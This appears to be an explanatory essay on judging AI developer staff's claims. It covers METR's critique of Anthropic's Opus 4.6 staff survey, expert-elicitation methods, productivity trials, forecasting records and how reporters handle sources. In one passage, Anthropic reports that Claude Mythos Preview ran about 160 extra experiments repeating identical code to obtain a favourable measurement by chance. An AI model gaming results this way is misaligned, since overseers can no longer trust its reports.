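The survey's title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the next of Anthropic's safety levels, so staff could see that their answers might affect how the company had to treat the model. The opening line was fairly even-handed, describing the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4". But the table with the most important question was labelled as helping Anthropic understand which abilities of an L4 "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which suggests an answer to respondents.

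METR thought it plausible that this wording made staff somewhat more likely to understate the model's abilities, but rated it a minor issue. The first round supports that rating to some extent, since five people gave a higher answer despite the label, but nobody can tell how many more would have done so on a neutral form. A developer could easily test this by randomly assigning half the staff to each wording.

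METR also rated the selective follow-up a minor issue, though five employees had first given higher answers and Anthropic could report none only after following up with them. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five hard, but it had received only summaries of the exchanges.

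Following up with only some respondents can distort a result even without any pressure on them. Suppose that on careful reflection 13 of 16 people would say "unlikely" and three would say "likely". Two of the 13 misread the question and tick "likely", and two of the three misread it and tick "unlikely". The mistakes cancel out, so the first count is 13 to 3, which is correct. If the company then talks only to the three who ticked "likely", two of them correct themselves and the count becomes 15 to 1. If it talks to everybody, all four correct themselves and the count stays at 13 to 3.

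Anthropic had a good reason to contact people whose answers conflicted, but it could have checked the other eleven for conflicts too. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, and someone near the top of that range who also ticked "unlikely" would have been worth contacting. The fairest procedure is to send everyone the same clarification and let everyone answer again. If the company has time to speak to only some people, it should write down in advance which contradictions will prompt a call, including those that suggest an answer is too low as well as those that suggest it is too high.

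### METR's verdict

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field of research, rather than on the survey. In the summary it published on May 8, METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic also privately gave METR an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found these helpful but still thought it needed outside evidence.

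The criticism carries some weight because METR published it under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the review. Anthropic was also candid, calling its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and preparing the kind of sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required.

METR also doubted that the survey asked about the right event. A model might run all the experiments, write all the code and analyse all the results while people still chose what to study. Such a model would not have fully automated a researcher's job, but it could greatly speed up AI development, which is the danger the threshold is meant to detect. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" on whether falling short of full automation was enough to consider the risk low. A better survey would have asked separately about replacing researchers and about speeding up research.

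### What a better survey would look like

A new form can address METR's criticisms fairly directly. The last row of the table covers a gap that Anthropic itself disclosed. Anthropic had not set how many "likely" answers would prevent it from ruling out the threshold, though it expected a model at the threshold to get many.

| Anthropic's survey | A better version |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer was "below 50%" | Any percentage, with odds for small chances |
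| A label mentioned abilities "we don't expect to see" | "Which of these tasks can the model do now, and which could it do in three months?" |
| 16 people answered | A random sample of at least 50, or everyone on several teams |
| Some had used earlier versions of the model, and the report did not give their experience | Each person records the version, the tools and the hours of use |
| Anthropic questioned only the five with higher answers | Everyone gets the same clarification and answers again |
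| No decision rule in advance | The company states beforehand which results would change its decision |

The question also needs more precise terms. Anthropic's form specified "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but the risk report left out the word "modest". One person may take it to mean a week's work by one engineer, and another a quarter's work by ten. A clearer question would state a budget, such as three engineers for three months, and specify who would judge whether the model had done the job.

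METR rated the sample size a minor issue, and the arithmetic explains why a larger one would help only so much. If 16 employees chosen at random all say no, up to about 17% of the whole staff could still disagree with them, at 95% confidence. With 100 employees the limit falls to 3%. But this measures only how well the sample represents the staff, who may all be wrong together. If b is the error they share, σ is the spread of their individual answers and n is the number of people, the expected squared error of their average is

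b² + σ²/n

Suppose staff estimates are 15 percentage points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Asking 100 people instead of 16 reduces the typical error of their average only from 15.8 points to 15.1.

METR considered poor calibration a significant issue because software developers in a trial had misjudged how AI affected their own work. They overestimated the benefit, whereas the concern about Anthropic's survey was that staff would underestimate the model. The trial is therefore a reason to distrust such answers, but it doesn't show in which direction to correct them. METR was especially doubtful that people could judge the limits of a model they had barely used, so it is important to record each person's experience with the model. An evaluator can then check whether heavy and light users disagree.

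### Asking about value, and asking managers

Developers also ask staff how much more productive AI makes them. Anthropic's sixteen respondents gave a median estimate of 100%, meaning AI made them twice as productive, but it is not obvious what they were measuring. After Anthropic reported a fourfold gain for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research noted in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the meaning of "productivity uplift" was unclear. One reading is that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into each hour.

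METR (2026), drawing on its survey of 349 technical workers, recommends asking how much more value people produce with AI rather than how much faster they finish their tasks. Speed is misleading because people take on different work once AI makes it faster to do. Suppose a researcher without AI can run four experiments in a 40-hour week, at ten hours each. With AI, an experiment takes five hours, and she can make an interactive chart in one hour instead of twenty. She runs seven experiments and makes five charts. The same work would have taken 170 hours without AI, so she reports that she is more than four times as fast. But if a chart is worth a tenth of an experiment, she has produced the value of 7.5 experiments instead of four, just under twice as much.

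METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys have been thinking of the 170 hours. METR's own form asks how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. METR expected the number of copies to be higher, since dividing work among people makes it less efficient, but the answers did not clearly show this. People find such questions hard, but comparing several versions at least shows how much an estimate depends on the wording.

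METR also advises asking managers, or staff who study productivity, about gains across the company. METR thinks they might give more grounded answers because they are closer to decisions about whether AI is worth its cost. That is plausible for questions about output. But someone who corrects a model's mistakes all day may know better than their manager whether it can do a junior researcher's job. Managers may also feel more responsible for the company's official position. An evaluator should ask both groups and report their answers separately.

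### Anthropic's next survey

Anthropic next surveyed staff about Claude Mythos Preview. That model already existed when METR finished its review, so the survey does not show how Anthropic responded to the published criticism. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported answers from 18 people. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding.

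This time Anthropic did not contact anyone to clarify their answers, though it said it suspected that doing so would lower the numbers, as it had before. Leaving the first answers alone avoids selective follow-up, but it makes the two surveys easy to misread. The published results rose from none of 16 to five of 18, but the first answers were five of 16 and five of 18, which suggests no rise. With samples this small, neither comparison can show much about a real change in opinion.

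Anthropic had meanwhile changed the threshold. The new threshold is met if a model could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. A model that could replace one entry-level employee would fall well short of the first condition. The survey therefore mattered less, and Anthropic said only that the results were consistent with its conclusion.

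Anthropic based the new decision mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy and drew on conversations with staff and on watching research at the company. Anthropic acknowledged that the grounds for such a judgement are hard to show outsiders, and it published several examples of the model's failures as partial evidence. In one, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, many of which repeated identical code to try to get a favourable measurement by chance. An evaluator with access could check these cases, which is an advantage over survey answers. But Anthropic picked them to illustrate weaknesses, so they don't show how often the model fails. Replacing a flawed survey with one official's impression has probably made the decision harder to check.

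### Cooke's classical model

Evaluators and journalists cannot find out whose probabilities deserve trust just by wording their questions better. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed a way to measure how far each expert's probabilities can be trusted in his book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). He called it the classical model, and analysts have since used it in fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology.

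The analyst first writes the target questions, whose answers nobody knows, and adds perhaps ten "seed" questions from the same field. The analyst knows the seed answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For every question, each expert gives a low number that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high number that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, and if the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

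The analyst then compares these expected shares, p, with the observed shares, s, using

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

I(s, p) is zero when s and p match and grows as they diverge. With N seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I(s, p). This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done at least this badly by chance. A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't get a large weight by giving very wide ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the analyst can set it to zero for anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

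Suppose three employees answer ten seed questions, then estimate how many months of tooling work a model would need before it could replace an entry-level researcher. The information scores here are invented, but the calibration scores follow from the counts.

| | Engineer | Manager | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% figure | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Between the 5% figure and the median | 4 | 4 | 2 |
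| Between the median and the 95% figure | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Above the 95% figure | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Share of the total weight | 64% | 36% | 0.3% |
| Stated chance of three months or less | 10% | 20% | 1% |

A simple average of the three forecasts is about 10%. The weighted average is about 14%, because it gives almost no weight to the researcher, who was most confident that the model would fall short. The researcher's ranges should have contained nine of the ten true answers but contained only four.

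Critics have asked whether weights that fit the seed questions also work on other questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke examined this in 2017 with data from 33 studies. They set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted forecasts usually did better than simple averages.

### The IDEA protocol

According to Anthropic, some of the five employees who first gave higher answers had been thinking of an easier or different threshold. Cooke's method might not have caught this, because a well-calibrated person can still misread a question. In the IDEA protocol, experts make a private estimate, discuss the question, and then make a second private estimate, which helps address the problem. Anca Hanea and colleagues described the protocol in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (2017), and Victoria Hemming and colleagues published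 a practical guide in 2018.

A facilitator recruits a varied group and gives everyone the same question and background material. Each person investigates alone, then states the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best guess, in that order. Starting with the extremes encourages people to consider reasons on both sides before they settle on a number. For quantities such as a number of months, they also say how confident they are that the truth lies within their range. The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers under code names. The group discusses why the answers differ, shares evidence and clears up ambiguous wording, but doesn't have to agree. Everyone then answers again in private, and the facilitator combines the second answers, usually by averaging them.

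Suppose five employees first guess 2%, 5%, 5%, 40% and 60%. When they discuss their answers, they learn that the two with the highest guesses had assumed a year of tooling work instead of three months, and that two of the others had never heard of an experimental tool that doubles the model's performance. Their second answers are 2%, 5%, 8%, 12% and 15%, and the average falls from 22% to 8%. One of the low answers also rises, which could not have happened if the facilitator had spoken only to the two people with high answers.

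### Using these methods inside a developer

Seed questions are easy to find at a developer. Staff could estimate how a new model will score on a test that nobody has run yet, or how many of the next month's AI-written code changes their colleagues will have to reverse. Questions about future results are safer than questions about past ones, which staff could look up or remember. The evaluator should choose the questions, because the company could pick ones that favour employees whose views it likes.

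Cooke's weights have a serious limitation when experts judge their own employer's product, because the seed questions measure skill but not honesty on the target question. An employee can answer ten seed questions honestly, earn a large weight, and then slant the one answer that matters to the employer. The method therefore suits questions on which staff have little to lose, such as next month's test results, better than questions whose answers could delay a release.

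IDEA has the opposite weakness. Participants can correct a misreading through discussion, but they can also learn the company's preferred answer, especially if a senior manager is in the room. Code names offer little protection in a group of five colleagues who know each other's opinions. An outside evaluator could run the exercise, keep managers in a separate group, and collect the first answers directly so that the company could not see or revise them. If the second answers moved sharply towards the official position, the evaluator could check whether the discussion had raised new evidence, which would justify the change, or had only reminded staff what the company hoped to conclude.

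IDEA is the better starting point for a group the size of Anthropic's. It doesn't require a record of each person's accuracy, and it would have given all sixteen employees the clarification that only five received. The evaluator could add a few seed questions, whose answers can be checked, to start building that record, but should not weight anyone's estimates by their scores on so few questions.

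## How accurate staff are about AI's effects and progress

Very few employees of AI developers have a record of estimates that were checked against results, so evaluators mostly have to judge their reliability from how well similar people have done. These include programmers who estimated how AI affected their own work and AI professionals who forecast the next year's models. Both groups have made large mistakes, and not always in the same direction.

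### METR's trial with experienced programmers

METR's doubts about Anthropic's staff survey came partly from a trial it had run in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 programmers from large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and copy) and paid them $150 an hour. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor. They completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each.

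METR randomly chose which tasks allowed AI, so it could attribute a difference in working time to AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, so their estimate afterwards was off by about 40 percentage points. The confidence interval was wide, from 2% longer to 39% longer, but even at 2% they would have overestimated AI's benefit by 22 points.

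They were much better at comparing tasks. Their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with their actual times, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time. An evaluator could therefore reasonably trust an engineer who says that AI helps more with one kind of work than another, but still doubt the engineer's estimate of how much it helps.

Becker and colleagues think that over-optimism about AI contributed to the slowdown, presumably because people kept using it where it did not help. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster, though the trial could not establish that.

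METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result, and paid them up to $50 or $100 according to the squared error of their forecasts. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and the machine learning experts by 38%. Both averages were further from the measured result than the programmers' own forecasts. Some of the machine learning experts worked at leading AI developers, so this is the closest the trial came to testing the people whom evaluators interview. But the published average combines them with academics, and the experts were predicting other people's work from a description.

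METR knows of no other study that compared people's estimates with a measurement of the same people's work, so the 40-point figure rests on 16 programmers. They resemble AI developers' engineers in skill and experience, but they worked on old, very large projects that they knew extremely well, which made it harder for AI to help them. The trial is good evidence that skilled people can misjudge AI's effect on their work even just after using it, but it does not justify subtracting 40 points from an OpenAI or Anthropic engineer's estimate.

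### Why METR's newer estimate is probably too low

METR's second experiment did not find the slowdown again. It began in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR believes AI was probably speeding people up more by early 2026 than it had a year before.

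METR calls its new estimate a likely lower bound because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some programmers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

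Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, each of which would take ten hours without AI. AI saves no time on six of them and 80% of the time on the other four, so it saves 32 hours out of 100. If the programmer submits only the first six, because those are the ones they don't mind doing by hand, the experiment will show no saving.

A second difficulty was that some people ran several AI agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, and could not say how long a task had taken. Both problems would probably be worse inside an AI developer, where staff have the best models and use them habitually. An employee who says AI has doubled their speed may well be right, and an evaluator can't dismiss the claim by citing the 2025 trial.

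METR has tried a cheaper method that developers could copy. It took 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff had done with Claude Code, a coding agent, in January 2026, and had another AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The ratio of this estimate to the time the staff had spent ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds, since people choose the tasks on which AI helps most and take on some that they would otherwise have skipped. Time spent on other work also lowers the overall gain. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done.

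Several of the seven also estimated their own gains for a few days, and every estimate was below METR's calculated figure, the opposite of the 2025 result. This does not show that they were underestimating, because in most of the 34 cases where METR could compare the AI model's time estimate with a person's, the model's was longer.

The lower bound is near zero and the upper bound can be as high as 13, so an evaluator can't yet confirm or refute most individuals' claims about their own productivity. Developers hold far more of these records than METR does. An evaluator with access to them could at least check whether the staff who report the largest gains also have the most finished work in their records.

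### The survey of 349 technical workers

METR's survey of technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026, has no measurement to check the answers against, so it is more useful for showing how much answers depend on the question and on who replies. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but when METR asked in three different ways about the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. A developer that asked only about speed could therefore report a gain one and a half to two times as large as one that asked the same staff about value.

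On one of the value questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. They gave the March 2025 figure from memory, and it describes a period when METR was measuring a slowdown among programmers in its trial. The respondents may have been right, since they were different people doing different work, but the programmers in the trial also mistakenly remembered a gain of about that size.

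METR's own employees reported lower gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates towards the truth. But they may have corrected too far, or AI may help less with the work they do. An evaluator could test whether knowing about the trial changes people's answers by describing it to a random half of a developer's staff before asking them all the same question. To learn whether the answers become more accurate, the evaluator would also need to measure the staff's work.

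Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among METR's own staff and their contacts. A response rate this low can badly distort a result. Suppose a mailing list is half AI enthusiasts and half sceptics, and 3% of the enthusiasts reply but only 1% of the sceptics. The overall response rate is 2%, and three quarters of the replies come from enthusiasts.

METR looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It was confident that two of them, whose public work it could see, had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because the abilities they described did not match its own sense of what AI agents can do. One person seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, although METR thought this was a gain in quantity rather than value. It could not judge the last two.

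This is a good reason to distrust answers of "ten times", but it is weak evidence about typical answers, because the most extreme answers in any survey are the most likely to be mistakes. METR did not describe a similar check on typical answers. An evaluator inside a developer could choose respondents at random and check their answers against their code, experiments and internal reports, most of which the public never sees.

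METR also asked people what they would give up to keep using AI for a month. The median answer was 29% of a month's salary. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and it had to estimate the salaries. It suggests actually taking access away from some respondents, so that people have a reason to answer carefully.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Nobody appears to have published a scored set of forecasts by the staff of an AI developer. Executives often make predictions, but few that anyone can score. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was "increasingly likely" to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, but he gave no probability or way to test the claim. Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, a deadline that has not yet passed.

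Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, has published predictions with dates and numbers in *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote in which AI advances very quickly. He and his colleagues graded their own predictions in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. This is a clear miss, but it is a single prediction, made after Kokotajlo had left OpenAI.

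A larger sample comes from a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen in AI during 2025. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Three quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The respondents probably resemble developers' younger safety staff more than most samples do, though they volunteered online. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with what happened.

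| Question | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
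| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

They predicted test scores well, except the one for cybersecurity, but predicted revenue and public concern badly. Their forecasts about danger were also mixed. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time would have given, although three events are too few to support a firm conclusion.

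The error about weapons matters most for estimates of catastrophic risk. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters did not expect models to give meaningful help to people with little training, and some thought OpenAI would be reluctant to announce a higher level. Even forecasters who predicted the results of mathematics and research tests almost exactly gave this outcome less than a one-in-three chance. Those who expected AI to match humans at every job by 2030 predicted the test scores about as accurately as those who expected it later.

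Outside experts have more often underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. It asked them, among other things, when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Systems did so in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

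Across four tests of AI, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The four results are not independent, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed them all. Across all 38 questions that had answers by then, including some on climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple continuation of existing trends.

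A later panel made a similar mistake. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five.

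These records give evaluators a reason to listen when a developer's staff expect faster progress than outsiders do. They do not show that the staff are better calibrated, because nobody has scored the staff on the same questions. Scoring them would be easy. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a round in which the panel forecast near-term results on METR's time-horizon test, which measures how long a task AI can complete. A developer's staff could answer the same question on the same day, without using unpublished results.

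Among the 169 people in the 2022 study, the institute found almost no correlation between how accurately they forecast short-term events and what they believed about long-term risks. Even a good score on short-term questions therefore would not show whose view of catastrophe to trust.

### Pressures on what informants say

The errors described so far are honest ones, but an informant may also have reasons to slant an answer, or may not know enough to give a good one. No published study seems to have measured how strongly these factors affect AI developers' staff, so the directions in this table are reasoned guesses.

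| Pressure | Claims about what AI can do | Claims about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Owning shares in the company | Higher | Lower |
| Loyalty to colleagues | Higher | Lower |
| Fear of losing a job or being sued | Little effect, unless the ability is secret | Lower, or silence |
| Knowing only one team's work | Could be wrong either way | Could be wrong either way |
| Worry about AI | Higher | Higher |
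| Grievance after leaving | No clear effect | Higher |

Employees who own shares gain if investors believe that the company's models are powerful and safe. Safety researchers who want governments to act may also emphasize how powerful the models are. Agreement between the two groups about a model's abilities is weaker evidence than it seems, because both have a reason to overstate those abilities. Their incentives differ on how dangerous the model is, so agreement about that is stronger evidence.

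Fear of reprisal can keep people from speaking at all. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter about this, six of them anonymously. According to The Hill, they wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked developers not to enforce bans on criticizing the company over risk. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 has probably made other staff more cautious, whatever legal protection they have, and even if the company's account of the dismissals is correct.

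Leaving a company removes some of these pressures and adds others. Former employees no longer risk losing their jobs, but they may still own shares, and some resent how the company treated them. Their knowledge also goes out of date within months. Current employees have newer information, but often only about their own team's work.

An evaluator can allow for a person's motives by asking how likely they would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company skipped a safety test. A loyal employee would admit it 30% of the time if it were true and say so by mistake 1% of the time if it were false. A former employee with a grievance would claim it 90% of the time if it were true and 15% of the time if it were false.

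| | Chance that the company skipped the test |
|---|---|
| Before asking anyone | 20% |
| The loyal employee says that it did | 88% |
| The former employee says that it did | 60% |
| The loyal employee says that it did not | 15% |
| The former employee says that it did not | 3% |

A critic's denial nearly settles the matter, while a loyal employee's barely changes the estimate, so reporters and evaluators have good reason to ask critics what they think the company did well.

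### The staff letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It appears to offer the views of a very large number of insiders, which surveys have lacked. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026).

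The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. Someone could sign whether they put the chance of ever needing such tools at 1% or 90%. The signatures therefore give even less information about staff's probability estimates than Anthropic's survey of 16 staff, which at least separated answers above and below 50%.

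The share of staff who agreed with the letter is also hard to estimate from the number of signatures. For illustration, if 10,000 people at these companies saw the letter, about 13% of them signed. The share who agreed would then be about 13% if everyone who agreed signed, 26% if half of them did, and 66% if one in five did. The people who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs, or had no time to read it. Some people may also have signed because their chief executive had, so the share who agreed could be below 13%.

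Signing the open letter does not seem to have required much courage. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress, and that the company hoped to help develop ways to do so. Employees could also sign without expecting their own company to lose ground. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that none of them can risk slowing down alone. A rule that bound all of them would remove that problem, so even a shareholder who cared only about money might support it.

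Signatures are stronger evidence of conviction when they go against an employer's interests. In an earlier letter, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* says both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, so the signers were opposing something their employers might have been about to do.

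"Pacing the Frontier" is still useful because it shows that more than a thousand people with direct knowledge of the technology, including some who run the companies, were willing to say publicly that the world should prepare to control the pace of AI development. To find out how likely they think it is that such control will be needed, and whether their colleagues agree, an evaluator would have to privately ask a random sample of staff for a probability and a date.

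## How reporters find sources inside AI companies and confirm what they say

Reporters cannot sample a developer's staff at random, because no company would give them a list of employees. They talk to whoever they can find who is willing. Then they try to establish how each person knows what they claim, obtain documents, find someone else who can confirm the account, and ask the company about it. News organizations have published rules for most of these steps. The rules work less well for claims about AI models than for claims about politicians, because a reporter usually cannot examine the model.

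### Finding people who know

When Uber was still privately held, Jessica Lessin, founder of the technology news site The Information, wrote that reporters could get data about private companies only from insiders who were reluctant to talk. The same is true of much of an AI developer's safety work. Even Google, which publishes financial results every quarter, did not publicly mention three break-ins by its Gemini model until The Wall Street Journal took up the story.

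People who have just left are the easiest to identify, since many announce it online. Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Vox's reporting on the agreements followed two prominent departures. Research papers list their authors, and court filings name witnesses. Contractors can also be useful. In *Anonymous Sources*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that advises insiders, describes how more than 30 current and former xAI workers who label data told Business Insider that users had asked the chatbot Grok for child sexual abuse material. These workers were good witnesses to what users typed, but they probably knew little about how xAI trained the model.

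Reporters disagree about where to look for sources. In The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?*, Jasmine Sun, who covers AI for The Atlantic, complains that too few journalists live in San Francisco. Cade Metz of The New York Times, who lives there, recommends travelling to places such as Toronto, Europe and China, where people see the technology differently. Living in San Francisco is more practical for meeting staff, since an engineer is more likely to confide in someone over coffee than by email. But a reporter who meets everyone at the same few parties can hear the same story from many people who all got it from one person.

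Even the first contact can expose a source. A message to a work address leaves a record that the employer can read, so reporters usually try a private number or an encrypted app such as Signal.

### Agreeing on terms

The reporter and the source need to agree on how the reporter may use what the source says. The news agency AP (2024) tells its staff to set the ground rules explicitly before any interview in which the source expects some anonymity, because people use the same terms differently. The middle column of the table gives AP's definitions.

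| Term | What it allows | What could appear if an engineer said that the company had skipped a test |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | The reporter may use the information and name the source | The claim, with the engineer's name and job |
| Background | The reporter may publish on conditions negotiated with the source, who usually accepts a description of their position but not their name | The claim, from "an engineer who works on testing" |
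| Off the record | The reporter may not publish the information | Nothing, unless the reporter learns it from someone else |

An engineer who says "off the record" may only mean "don't use my name", and a reporter who takes the phrase literally needlessly loses the story. Another engineer may say "on background" and believe that nothing will be published. Some reporters also treat off-the-record remarks as leads to confirm elsewhere, which a source may not expect.

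The source should also know who else will learn their name. RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources*, guidance from an American association of broadcast journalists, advises reporters to warn sources that others in the newsroom may need to know who they are. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Anonymous source policy* requires reporters to discuss this with anyone who asks for confidentiality. It also requires a managing editor or someone more senior to approve stories from unattributed sources.

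A promise of anonymity can have legal force. Two newspapers promised not to name a political consultant, then named him, and he lost his job the day the stories appeared. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the newspapers from his claim.

Reporters covering AI have some further points to settle with a source in advance. The source may let the reporter describe a test result but not quote the slide it came from or show that slide to an outside researcher who could explain it. The reporter should also ask which details they may put to the company, because the company can learn as much from a question as from an article.

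### Keeping the source's name secret

Employers can search for a source even when the reporter keeps a promise of confidentiality. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal Slack messages, email and documents. According to AIWI, the team gave it news articles, and it compared their text with internal communications to find out who had access to the leaked information. The report came from one anonymous person, so the evidence is fairly thin, but any developer could easily do such a search.

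A source is much more likely to be identified after several stories than after one. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees. A reporter's first story uses a document that 300 of them have opened, the second uses a document opened by 200, and the third uses a Slack channel with 150 members. If access overlapped only by chance, about 20 people besides the source would have opened both documents, and only about one of those would also be in the channel. In practice more people would fit, because colleagues on the same team read the same things, but the list of possible sources would still be short.

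Reporters can reduce the risk of exposing a source by paraphrasing instead of quoting, leaving out details that only a few people knew, and not publishing images of files, which may carry hidden marks. They can also look for the same information somewhere more people have access to. The drawback is that readers have less reason to believe a paraphrase without details.

### Establishing how the source knows

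AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* permits anonymous information only if it comes from a credible source with direct knowledge, reveals important facts that would otherwise stay hidden, and cannot be obtained any other way. Direct knowledge is the hardest condition to establish at an AI developer. A researcher may know from lunch conversations that a new model "did badly on safety" without having seen the results.

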